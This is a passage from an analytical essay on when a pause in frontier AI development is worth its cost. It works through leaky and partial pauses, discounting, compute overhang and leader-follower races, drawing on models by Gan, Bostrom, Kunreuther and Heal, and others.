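| **Do not pay** | 100 (65%) | 200 (35%) |

Both rows have the same average, 135, and the same variance. The protection has an effectiveness of 0.46 and the person is exactly at the corrected threshold, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent to paying. Paying makes a good result likely but leaves a smaller chance of a very bad one. People who particularly dislike a small chance of a very bad result are downside risk-averse (their utility function has a positive third derivative), and all of them should refuse to pay.

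Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth. A person with these preferences would pay at most about 27.4 for this partial protection, less than the 30 by which it reduces the expected loss. The same person would pay up to about 72.5 to remove the danger entirely, more than the expected loss of 65. In this example, risk aversion lowers the value of partial protection and raises the value of complete protection.

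This can reverse when the loss is unlikely. Peter credits Jullien and colleagues with showing in 1999 that greater risk aversion increases self-protection only if the probability of loss is low enough. Paying for protection hurts most when the loss happens anyway, and that outcome carries little weight if it is improbable. Suppose the chance of losing 100 is 5 percent and protection would halve it. A risk-neutral person would pay up to 2.5, and the person with logarithmic preferences would pay up to about 3.35. Risk aversion may therefore still favour a leaky pause when the probability of catastrophe is a few percent. When catastrophe is probable, risk aversion is more likely to count against a pause that barely breaks even.

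A person's support for a pause also doesn't show that they are more cautious in general. According to Peter, Sweeney and Beard proved that no two people can have a fixed ranking by caution. In any pair, each person would spend more than the other on some form of self-protection.

All of this theory measures losses in money. Philip Cook and Daniel Graham objected that Ehrlich and Becker's account covers goods that a market can price, and that irreplaceable goods lacked a similar theory. The difference matters if the catastrophe is human extinction, because having paid for a pause would hardly make that outcome worse when nobody is left to bear the expense.

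Peter describes a model that fits this case better, in which the cost of protection arises only when things go well. Liu and colleagues designed it for people who hire a lawyer and pay only if they win. In this model, Dionne and Eeckhoudt's objection to self-protection no longer applies, and greater risk aversion always favours more protection. If people lost control of AI but survived, their situation would be closer to the standard model, since they would bear that loss and also have gone without the benefits that the pause delayed.

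### Avoiding very large losses

A decision-maker might care more about very large losses than about the average loss. This concern leads Stephenson to accept more false alarms. That argument also depends on protection that works, since in Stephenson's model acting every day removes all variation in the total loss.

Stephenson's example has 30 days, a 1-in-30 chance of the hazard each day, a loss of 1 and a protection cost of 0.1. Acting every day costs exactly 3. Never acting costs 1 on average, but it costs 4 in a month so bad that at most one month in a hundred is worse. Someone who cares only about such months should act every day. But if the protection prevents only 80 percent of the losses, acting every day costs 5 in a similarly bad month, which makes it worse than never acting both on average and in the bad months.

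This comparison uses value-at-risk, the loss that only a small chosen share of outcomes exceeds. This measure can give strange results for a single catastrophe. Suppose a pause costs 2, the catastrophe would cost 100 and its probability is 5 percent. A half-effective pause lowers the probability to 2.5 percent, but the catastrophe is still among the worst 1 percent of outcomes, so the value-at-risk at that level rises from 100 to 102. By this measure the pause is worse than no pause, even though it halves the chance of catastrophe. A pause more than 80 percent effective would lower the probability below 1 percent and the value-at-risk to 2. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the catastrophe would do better to compare its probability with and without the pause.

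## A pause that only delays the danger

Every developer could obey a pause for its full length and still face the same danger when it ended. The pause would then only have delayed the danger, and the value of the delay would depend on what people did with the extra time.

### What a year of delay is worth by itself

Suppose a one-year pause postpones the catastrophe by exactly a year and changes nothing else. The only benefit is that the loss comes later. Economists handle this with a discount rate, which gives less weight to gains and losses that are further away. At 3 percent a year, a loss one year from now counts for exp(−0.03) = 0.970 of the same loss today, so the effectiveness of the pause is

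e = 1 − exp(−0.03) = 0.0296.

With the illustrative cost–loss ratio of 0.02, the action threshold is 0.02/0.0296, or about 68 percent, compared with 2 percent for a complete pause. If the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent and the loss is 100, the pause averts an expected loss of 0.15 but costs 2.

Pausing for longer doesn't lower this threshold if every year of pause costs the same. A second year postpones the catastrophe a little more at the same cost, and discounting shrinks that cost and the benefit by the same proportion. A permanent pause would prevent the catastrophe altogether, but its total discounted cost would be about 68, so its threshold would also be 68 percent.

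For people who don't give a catastrophe less weight merely because it comes later, the benefit of delay is the extra year of ordinary life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If L is the loss of those 40 years, a catastrophe that comes a year later takes about 39 of them, so e is about 0.025 and the threshold is about 80 percent. Counting future generations would make L much larger, but the delay would still save only one year. Because e falls in proportion as L rises, eL stays the same, and a larger L doesn't strengthen the case for a pause whose only benefit is one more year.

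### An epidemic that arrived a few days later

Early travel restrictions against COVID-19 are a well-studied case of delay with little prevention. On 23 January 2020, the Chinese authorities stopped travel to and from Wuhan. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions*, simulated the ban using a model that divides the world into more than 3,200 local populations linked by flights and ground travel. In the simulation, the ban made no noticeable difference to the epidemic in Wuhan and delayed it by 3 to 5 days in the rest of mainland China. Infected travellers had already taken the virus to several other cities, and the ban did not slow its spread there. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of early research on the pandemic, lists other estimates of the delay, of two and three days.

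At first the ban looked much more effective than this. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that in early February it cut the number of cases that travellers carried from mainland China to other countries by 77 percent. Within a few weeks the number was rising again because travellers were bringing the virus from Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Anyone who judges a pause by its first months could also overestimate its effect, because a pause that only postpones a catastrophe looks completely effective until the catastrophe happens.

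Stricter limits on travel would not have changed the result much. In the simulation, a 90 percent cut in traffic to and from mainland China delayed the epidemic there by no more than two weeks if the virus kept spreading as easily as before. The delay became much more useful when people also reduced transmission. When early isolation of cases and more careful behaviour cut transmission by a quarter, the peak moved from late April or early May to late June. Together with the 90 percent cut in travel, this reduced the number of cases reaching other countries on 1 March from 35 to 5.

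Tian and colleagues, in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, also found that the Wuhan restrictions came too late to keep the virus out of 262 other cities. But they credit a combination of measures with averting hundreds of thousands of infections. These included closing public transport and entertainment venues and banning public gatherings.

*Lessons from past pandemics*, a systematic review, describes a similar model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong, in which restrictions on air and land travel delayed the peak by about three and a half weeks. Even a 99 percent restriction reduced the size of the epidemic by no more than 10 percent. All of these figures come from models, since nobody could observe the same epidemic without the restrictions.

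### The danger of standing still and the danger of moving on

Gan's model of a single AI developer shows what would have to happen during a pause for the pause to do more than delay the danger. It covers the developer's takeoff, the period from when its AI fully automates software engineering to when its AI dominates top human experts. The model includes rivals only as a limit of about a year on how late the developer can be.

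The model separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from the AI system the developer already has, and accumulates with every month the system is in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the developer adds, but not on how long this takes.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both. The hazard in a given month is

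(h + k × speed) × exp(−S),

where h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is the capability gained per month. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

If nobody learns anything, slowing down makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and all the progress to top-expert AI carries a total step hazard of 0.2. A developer who takes ten months faces a cumulative hazard of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, or a 26 percent probability of catastrophe. One who takes twenty months faces 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, or 33 percent. A pause has the same drawback, because it postpones the remaining step hazard without reducing it, while state hazard keeps accumulating.

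### Deriving the effect of a pause

To find out when learning outweighs this extra exposure, Gan supposes that the developer pauses for δ months and then follows exactly the path it would have followed without the pause. The result depends on three quantities:

- m is the safety knowledge that the developer gains in each month of the pause.
- A is the cumulative hazard still ahead when the pause begins.
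- w is the hazard per month of standing still.

During the pause, the hazard starts at w and falls as knowledge grows, reaching w × exp(−mu) after u months. Added up over the pause, it comes to

w × (1 − exp(−mδ))/m.

When work resumes, the developer has mδ more knowledge than it would have had at the same stage. That multiplies all the remaining hazard by exp(−mδ), so the pause removes

A × (1 − exp(−mδ)).

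Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the change in cumulative hazard:

ΔH = −[(1 − exp(−mδ))/m] × (mA − w).

The part in square brackets is always positive, so the pause reduces the danger only if mA is greater than w. That is, a month of learning must remove more future hazard than a month of waiting adds now. The length of the pause affects the size of the change but not its direction. If the first month of a pause does harm, a longer pause does more harm. If the developer learns nothing, ΔH is δw, the hazard of waiting.

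### From 75 percent to 40 percent

In Gan's main example, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, so A is 1.386 at the start. The first model is not very dangerous, so pausing with it adds only 0.00235 a month to the cumulative hazard. Each month of safety research adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge and removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. For a 12-month pause at the start, the part in square brackets is 7.48 and mA − w is 0.117. Their product is 0.875, so the cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe falls to 40 percent.

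The effectiveness of this pause is (75 − 40)/75, or about 0.47, and its threshold is 4.3 percent. Someone who accepts the 75 percent would need to be 5.7 percent confident that such a takeoff had begun, compared with 2.7 percent if the pause were complete. Discounting the remaining catastrophes for coming a year later would raise the effectiveness by less than 0.02, so nearly all the value of the pause comes from what the developer learns.

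None of this is evidence that a pause would work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives both percentages "for the sake of example", and the 40 percent refers to a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government sets a limit, not to a pause. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and chooses m so that the formula gives 40 percent. The example shows how much a month of safety research would have to achieve if the two judgments were right.

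The answer also depends on how the developer uses its computing power during the pause. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company learns something just by watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that safety research receives. Putting the corresponding values of m into the formula gives these results for a 12-month pause at the start:

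| Use of computing power | Knowledge gained per month (m) | Risk after the pause | Effectiveness (e) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research also gets the share freed from capability work | 0.186 | 15% | 0.80 | 2.5% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 0.086 | 40% | 0.47 | 4.3% |
| Customers get everything | 0.043 | 57% | 0.24 | 8.4% |
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | 76% | −0.01 | None |

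All four pauses stop capability work for a year, and all four developers obey. But the threshold more than triples between the first row and the third, and in the last row the pause is slightly harmful. In the first row, safety research gets 11 times its usual share of computing power but progresses only about twice as fast.

The 75 percent figure is high compared with other estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and every hazard in the example shrank in proportion, the same pause would reduce the risk to 3.8 percent, for an effectiveness of 0.62 instead of 0.47. The pause removes 63 percent of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but leaky protection averts a smaller share of the risk when the hazard is large.

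### Pausing early or late

In Gan's example, three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in those three months. According to the formula, this is still the wrong time to pause.

A one-month pause at the start removes 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. Later pauses remove less, and from month 15.9 they add to it. By then the current model is so dangerous that waiting adds more hazard than learning removes, and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce. This turning point moves to month 16.7 if safety research gets the freed computing power, and to month 14.8 if customers get all of it. A developer who paused just before the end would face a hazard of about 0.6 a month, which means a more than 40 percent chance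 of catastrophe in the first month.

This result assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Gan assumes this because a top-expert AI still under human control might help make its successors safe. If the danger continued, knowledge gained late would reduce the danger in the years that followed, so a late delay would be worth more.

Two other changes could favour waiting. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained from weak models might not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the freed computing power:

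| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

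Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes occur together, and even then the gain is about 3 percentage points. Whether knowledge carries over matters much more. If half the knowledge is lost, the risk after an immediate pause doubles from 15 to about 30 percent, and e falls from 0.80 to 0.60. With a slower, 36-month takeoff, the best time to start the pause in the last row moves to month 26, and waiting until then gains 6 percentage points.

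The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, because going too fast is riskier then and smarter AIs could help with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and governance. Gan's second row counts against the point about smarter AIs, since tripling the productivity of safety research is not enough by itself to make waiting worthwhile, though a much larger increase might be.

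### Pausing once the dangerous system exists

Bostrom expects an increase of that kind. The working paper advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that is, developing the dangerous system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it. This pause differs from Gan's because the most capable model already exists and stays out of general use while researchers work on it.

The argument is that safety researchers cannot test a system before it is built, so until then they have to work with weaker models and with theories that may not apply. Once the system exists, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for the ways it fails and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and divides the time after the system is built into four phases. Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another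 year, moderate for several years and then very slow indefinitely, as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

For many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, the best pause in this model begins when the system is ready and lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, speeding up development is worthwhile because it brings the windfall sooner.

Bostrom's scenarios put the pace of safety work at 70 percent of the remaining risk per year in the first phase, 25 percent in the second, 5 or 10 percent in the third and 2 percent in the last. The pace before the system exists is also 5 or 10 percent. If the first phase lasts three months, and a year of delay costs the usual 2 units, the corrected rule gives:

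| When the year of delay comes | Effectiveness (e) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the system is ready | 0.40 | 5% |
| Before it exists, with progress of 10 percent a year | 0.10 | 20% |
| In the last phase | 0.02 | 100% |

The same length of delay, at the same cost, can therefore be a good investment or nearly worthless.

Gan and Bostrom disagree partly about how productive safety research is today. The 8.3 percent a month in Gan's example compounds to 64 percent a year, which is almost as fast as Bostrom's windfall, and it applies from the first day. At 10 percent a year, an early pause is much weaker under Gan's formula. It lowers the risk only from 75 to 72 percent, with e at 0.04 and the threshold at 51 percent.

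The two models also differ on how dangerous a finished system is before anyone deploys it. In Bostrom's model, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so holding the system back adds no danger from the system itself. In Gan's, a powerful system is dangerous for every month it exists. One month before the end of Gan's takeoff, the remaining hazard is 0.66, and pausing adds 0.18 a month. A pause at that point would break even only if safety research were about 3.2 times as productive as in the example, or if restrictions on the system cut the hazard of holding it by about 69 percent. A late pause therefore relies on people being able to contain a very capable system while they study it. Someone who doubts that they can should prefer an earlier pause, even though researchers would learn less.

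Bostrom measures the cost of waiting in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In the simplest version of the model, people face a yearly death rate d₀ of 1/40 before launch and d₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one, and safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate of r a year. The way to save the most years of life is to wait until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

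(d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + r).

If safety work removes 70 percent of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 2 percent. At 10 percent a year, the launch should come when the risk falls to 19 percent, and at 2 percent a year, when it falls to 54 percent. Slower progress justifies launching at a higher risk because more people die waiting for each reduction.

These tolerances are so high because Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who are already alive. By that standard, launching at once would be better than never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. Anyone who also cares whether humanity has a future will want to wait longer. Bostrom notes that even very long delays that make extinction less likely could in theory be best when future generations count. The argument for a safety windfall applies under either view, because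 it concerns when a month of delay adds the most safety.

A pause after the system is finished also gives people time to learn how dangerous it is. In another version of the model, Bostrom adds repeated safety tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The decision-maker starts out unsure whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which works better than any fixed-length pause. But the tests can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, and they are useless if the people in charge have already decided to launch.

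### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Gan's formula assumes that a developer resumes at its old speed, but chipmakers and data-centre builders may keep working during a pause. The computing power that accumulates while capability work is halted, called a compute overhang, allows faster progress afterwards. Bostrom counts it among the ways a pause can backfire. Progress might be explosive when the pause ends, and society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

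In Gan's model, the overhang makes an early pause safer. To isolate its effect, Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent but assumes that the developer learns nothing from safety research. Computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause at the start, which doubles the speed of research when work resumes. The developer then passes through each later capability level faster than it otherwise would, and reaches the end of the takeoff only about 5 months late.

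The state hazard falls because the developer spends less time with the most dangerous models, while the step hazard stays the same because the total capability added is unchanged. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster passage removes 0.201, so the risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent. The pause's effectiveness is therefore 0.06, which is low but higher than the constant-speed formula gives, and the threshold is 32 percent.

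The benefit disappears if the pause comes late, because the developer is then waiting with a more dangerous model. A 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that starts at month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points. The benefit also depends on later models being more dangerous than early ones. If every model had the same state hazard, the risk would depend only on the total time, which a pause always lengthens.

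All of this assumes that going faster does not make each step more dangerous. The assumption could easily be wrong, since a developer in a hurry has less time to test each model before training the next. Suppose the step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to the power b. Covering a given distance takes a time proportional to 1/speed, so the step hazard over that distance is proportional to

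speed^(b − 1).

Gan assumes that b = 1, so speed doesn't change the step hazard of a given journey. If b were 2, doubling the speed would double it. On Gan's path, with the same total danger at full speed, the faster progress after a 12-month pause would then add about 0.29 to the cumulative hazard. This is more than it removes in state hazard, so the risk would rise from 75 to about 78 percent, and the pause would have an effectiveness of about −0.04. The pause becomes harmful when b exceeds about 1.6, but nobody has measured b.

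The size of the overhang is also uncertain. In Gan's model, computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, but companies might buy fewer chips if a pause made frontier AI less profitable. The overhang would then be smaller when the pause ended, and so would both effects.

A developer could keep its original speed and use the extra computing power for safety research. After a year's growth, repeating its original path at that speed would take an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan considers a developer who devotes everything to safety research for a year, then repeats the path and gives all the spare computing power to safety research. If safety research is as productive as in the main example, the risk falls from 75 to 2 percent, an effectiveness of 0.97.

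However, customers get nothing for 30 months, which reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13 percent. Somebody would also have to make sure the developer kept to the slower path for 18 months after the pause ended.

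## A pause that binds only some developers

A pause ordered by one government, or agreed to by a few companies, would leave other developers free to continue. Coverage, s, is the share of the total danger that comes from the developers the pause binds, which may differ from their share of companies or chips. If one company in ten accounts for half of the danger, a pause that binds only that company has a coverage of 0.5. Suppose for now that the bound developers stop completely and everyone else carries on as before.

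### Half coverage is not half protection

Any one developer can cause the catastrophe, so the world is safe only if none of them does. Like a leaky pause, a pause with coverage s lowers the cumulative hazard from H to (1 − s)H. The absolute reduction in risk is therefore

exp(−(1 − s)H) − exp(−H).

At half coverage this gives:

| Risk with no pause | Risk with half coverage | Reduction (percentage points) | Effectiveness (e) |
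|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 29% | 21 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 50% | 25 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 68% | 22 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 | 0.09 |

As with other leaky protection, half coverage is close to half protection only when the danger is small. If two equally dangerous developers together bring a 99 percent risk, each alone would bring a 90 percent risk, because their 10 percent chances of causing no harm multiply to 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Stopping one of them therefore lowers the risk only from 99 to 90 percent.

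A half-coverage pause can reduce the risk by at most 25 percentage points. If x = exp(−H/2) is the chance of surviving one of the two halves, the reduction is x − x², which is largest at x = 0.5. The risk without a pause is then 1 − 0.25 = 75 percent, which happens to be the AI Futures Project's figure for full-speed development. Above 75 percent, the reduction shrinks as the risk without a pause rises, both in percentage points and as a share of that risk.

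### A band instead of a threshold

A pause is worth its cost when it reduces risk by more than C/L. This reduction rises and then falls, so the rule for a partial pause has both a lower and an upper limit. The band below is an illustration calculated from the formula, not a finding from the literature. It uses a cost–loss ratio of 0.2, ten times the usual one, to make both limits easy to see.

At half coverage the condition is x − x² > 0.2, which holds when x is between 0.276 and 0.724. The risk without a pause is 1 − x², so the pause is worthwhile when that risk is between about 48 and 92 percent. Below 48 percent, the danger is too small to justify the cost. Above 92 percent, the unbound developers will probably cause the catastrophe anyway. If C/L were above 0.25, a half-coverage pause would not be worthwhile at any level of risk.

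A complete pause at the same cost is worthwhile at any risk above 20 percent, with no upper limit, and its value keeps growing as the risk rises. With a coverage of 0.8, the pause is worthwhile at risks between 26 percent and 99.97 percent, so the upper limit hardly matters. The same is true at the usual cost–loss ratio of 0.02, where a pause with half coverage is worthwhile between 4 percent and 99.96 percent. The upper limit is a problem for pauses that are both expensive and narrow.

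Great pessimism therefore weakens the case for a partial pause and strengthens the case for a complete one. If the risk is 99 percent, binding the first of two equal developers reduces it by 9 percentage points, and binding the second removes the other 90. If the risk is 10 percent, the reductions are 4.9 and 5.1 points. A pessimist who supports a pause covering only one of the developers should do so mainly because it could lead to a pause covering both.

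The band leaves out the benefit of making a catastrophe come later, which the discounting example showed to be small.

The benefit of a partial pause also depends on what the pessimist is unsure about. If a 50 percent risk comes from a moderate hazard that everyone agrees on, half coverage averts 21 percentage points. If it comes from even odds between no danger and a 99 percent risk, half coverage averts only about 4.5 points, and at C/L = 0.2 the pause is not worthwhile even though 50 percent is inside the band. The second description may fit AI better, because if the danger depends on whether known methods can control very capable systems, the answer is probably much the same for every developer.

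### Interdependent security

The same formula appears in the economics of airport security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) considers two airlines that must each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags. Screening removes that danger, but a bomb can still arrive, with probability q, in a bag transferred from the other airline if that airline doesn't screen. A bomb in a transferred bag that began its journey in Malta destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988.

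If the other airline screens its bags, screening is worth pL. If the other airline doesn't, screening is worth only

pL(1 − q),

because with probability q the plane would be lost anyway. Setting p = 1 − exp(−sH) and q = 1 − exp(−(1 − s)H) turns this into the reduction formula for a partial pause, multiplied by L.

In the paper's example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1, the loss is 1,000 and screening costs 185. Screening is worth 200 to an airline whose rival screens and 180 to one whose rival doesn't. Each airline will therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. If both screen, each pays 185. If neither does, each has an expected loss of 280, and neither would gain by being the only one to screen.

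This is easier to fix than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to defect whatever the other does. At a cost between 180 and 200, an airline needs only a credible assurance that the other will screen. If the cost were between 200 and 280, both would still be better off if both screened, but each would prefer not to screen, whatever the other did, and only compulsion or a payment would get them to screen.

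An aircraft bomb can explode only once, which limits the damage that many careless airlines can do to a careful one. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with a computer network, where one machine with a virus can infect all the others, so the value of protecting one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. With the same p, q and L, protection is worth 180 with one unprotected machine on the network, 70 with ten and 24 with twenty. An AI catastrophe is more like the computer virus, since a loss of control at one company would also harm the others.

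### Whether one developer can tip the rest

The same dependence can also work in favour of protection. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) models airlines that differ from one another, where one airline's decision to screen can lead all the others to screen too. Three airlines start without screening. Screening would cost two of them 85 each, but it is worth only 71.25 to each of them. The third is much more likely to pass a bomb on to the others. Once it starts screening, for instance because a regulator requires it, screening becomes worth 90 to each of the other two, so they start as well.

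If screening cost one of those two airlines only 95, they would adopt it one after the other. The airline with the lower cost would follow the third airline. The other would then face no danger from anyone else's bags, so screening would be worth 100 to it, and it would start screening too. When each airline is equally likely to harm any of the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the airlines that pose the most danger to everyone else.

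For AI, this suggests binding the most dangerous developers first. Suppose a leader contributes 0.6 to the cumulative hazard and two followers contribute 0.2 each. A follower that pauses while everyone else is working averts 8.1 percentage points of risk. Once the leader has stopped, the same pause averts 14.8 points. A follower whose cost–loss ratio is 0.12 would therefore pause only if the leader had stopped.

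The analogy is weakest on cost. An airline pays the same for its scanners whether or not its rivals have them, but a follower in an AI race gives up more by pausing once the leader has stopped, because it loses a chance to take the lead. If that raised the follower's cost–loss ratio from 0.12 to 0.15, the leader's pause would not lead the follower to pause too.

Competition could also make the followers more dangerous. As with a leaky pause, doubling the remaining hazard would cancel the benefit of half coverage, but a smaller increase can make the pause not worth its cost. At a 75 percent risk, where half coverage averts the most, a pause with C/L = 0.2 stops being worthwhile if the unbound hazard rises by 15 percent. With the usual ratio of 0.02, the hazard would have to rise by 89 percent.

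### How long a leader can stop

How much room a leader has to pause depends on how the follower makes progress. In Gan's two-country model from November 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods (diffusion). It starts six months behind and always goes at full speed.

Let a be the speed of the follower's own research and G the gap in capability, and let diffusion close a fraction δ of the gap each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the speed a + δG. Diffusion therefore slows as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. The gap reaches zero after

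T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a

and G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. At its starting speed the follower would need only G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the first time by the second gives

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

Without diffusion, this ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. If u is 3.9, diffusion accounts for 80 percent of the follower's initial progress, the ratio is 2, and the lead lasts a year.

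Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan estimates it by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the leader is about six months ahead and that the follower would take about twelve months to catch up. In the full model, where research accelerates in both countries, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to match those figures. A rival that relied less on copying would catch up much faster. If it had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would take 4.4 months.

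A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In this model, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date, and the leader can match it with less than 1 percent of its computing power. A leader that gave only 0.5 percent of its computing power to capability research, and 25 percent to safety research, would lose its lead after about 20 months. Even a leader that stays ahead will have less time to spare if it lets the gap shrink.

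### An early pause helps and a late slowdown can hurt

If the first country to reach top-expert AI ends the danger from both countries, a full-speed race has an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with the freed computing power going to safety research, reduces this to 29 percent, an effectiveness of 0.64. Most of the gain comes from the leader's systems. The risk from them falls from 67 to 19 percentage points, while the risk from the follower's systems falls only from 13 to 10.

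Binding the follower for the same 12 months would reduce the risk only a little further, to 27 percent. The follower adds little risk because the leader finishes first, while the follower's systems are still fairly weak. The follower's participation mainly makes a longer pause possible. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without the follower overtaking it, but a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent risk.

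The 29 percent figure depends on the pause ending just as the follower catches up, so the leader would have to know the catch-up time in advance. The leader then pulls away again because it has far more computing power and the follower has nobody left to copy. If the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, a pause by the leader reduces the risk only from 87 to 49 percent, and it works best when it starts almost 15 months in.

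In this model, two rules that would make the leader safer if it had no follower make the world less safe when a follower is racing it. A monthly risk ceiling slows the leader just enough to keep its hazard under a limit. A research-model lag makes the leader do its AI research with a model that is several months old. With no follower, the ceiling reduces the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag reduces it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent. Their effectiveness is therefore about −0.21 and −0.09, respectively, so no probability of catastrophe would justify either rule.

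The difference comes mostly from timing. A pause at the start stops the leader while both countries' systems are weak, and the leader then uses the computing power it has accumulated to move quickly through the dangerous stretch. A ceiling or a lag slows the leader later, when its systems are already very capable, so the follower catches up and two countries run highly dangerous systems for longer than one would have. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

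### Does the first arrival end the danger?

All of these comparisons assume that the winner's arrival also ends the danger from the loser, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop or contain the other programme. Gan stipulates this, and it does not follow from anything else in the model. The alternative is that the follower carries on until it reaches top-expert AI too. Each policy has to be compared with a race under the same assumption:

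| Leader's policy while the follower races | Risk if the first arrival ends both dangers | Risk if both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed computing power to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Steady slowdown: 5% to capability research, 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slowest steady pace that keeps the lead, 25% to safety | 67% | 67% |
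| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research-model lag | 87% | 97% |

In the right-hand column, the early pause averts only 5 percentage points of risk. The coverage formula explains most of this. A 99 percent risk means a cumulative hazard of about 4.6, of which the leader contributes 1.386, or roughly 30 percent. The follower contributes more because its safety research is assumed to be half as productive. A policy that binds only the leader therefore has low coverage of a very large danger, which is the worst case for a partial pause.

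The ranking of policies also depends on whether the first arrival ends the danger. If it does, the early pause is the best policy in the table. If it doesn't, the best policy is the slowest pace that keeps the lead, which gives the follower less to copy and more time for its own safety research. The ceiling and the lag then do no noticeable harm, because they backfire only by delaying a first arrival that would have ended the danger.

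At the usual cost–loss ratio of 0.02, someone who accepts the first-arrival assumption should support the 12-month pause once they are about 4 percent confident that such a race has begun, whereas someone who rejects it would need to be about 40 percent confident. The assumption is a strong one, because a country that wins by a few months might have neither the means nor the will to shut down a rival's programme, and trying to do so could start a war.

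Sharing safety research could make up for much of the protection lost when a pause doesn't cover every developer. If both countries run to completion and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the leader's pause reduces the risk from 94 to 47 percent. Making the follower's safety research as productive as the leader's would alone bring the risk after the pause to 62 percent. Keeping capability research secret also helps. Under the first-arrival assumption, halving diffusion lets the leader pause for about 15 months, which lowers the risk to 18 percent. A leader would therefore want to publish its safety research and keep the rest secret, though it may not always be able to separate the two.

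### When rivals slow down too

The follower in Gan's model always races, so it cannot respond to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (a full race), and each can see the other's progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above this threshold. It would permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard does not fall as that firm gets further above the threshold.

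A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β, smaller than α, with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard. There are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and firms that are level at the threshold cannot keep to a safe pace.
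- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

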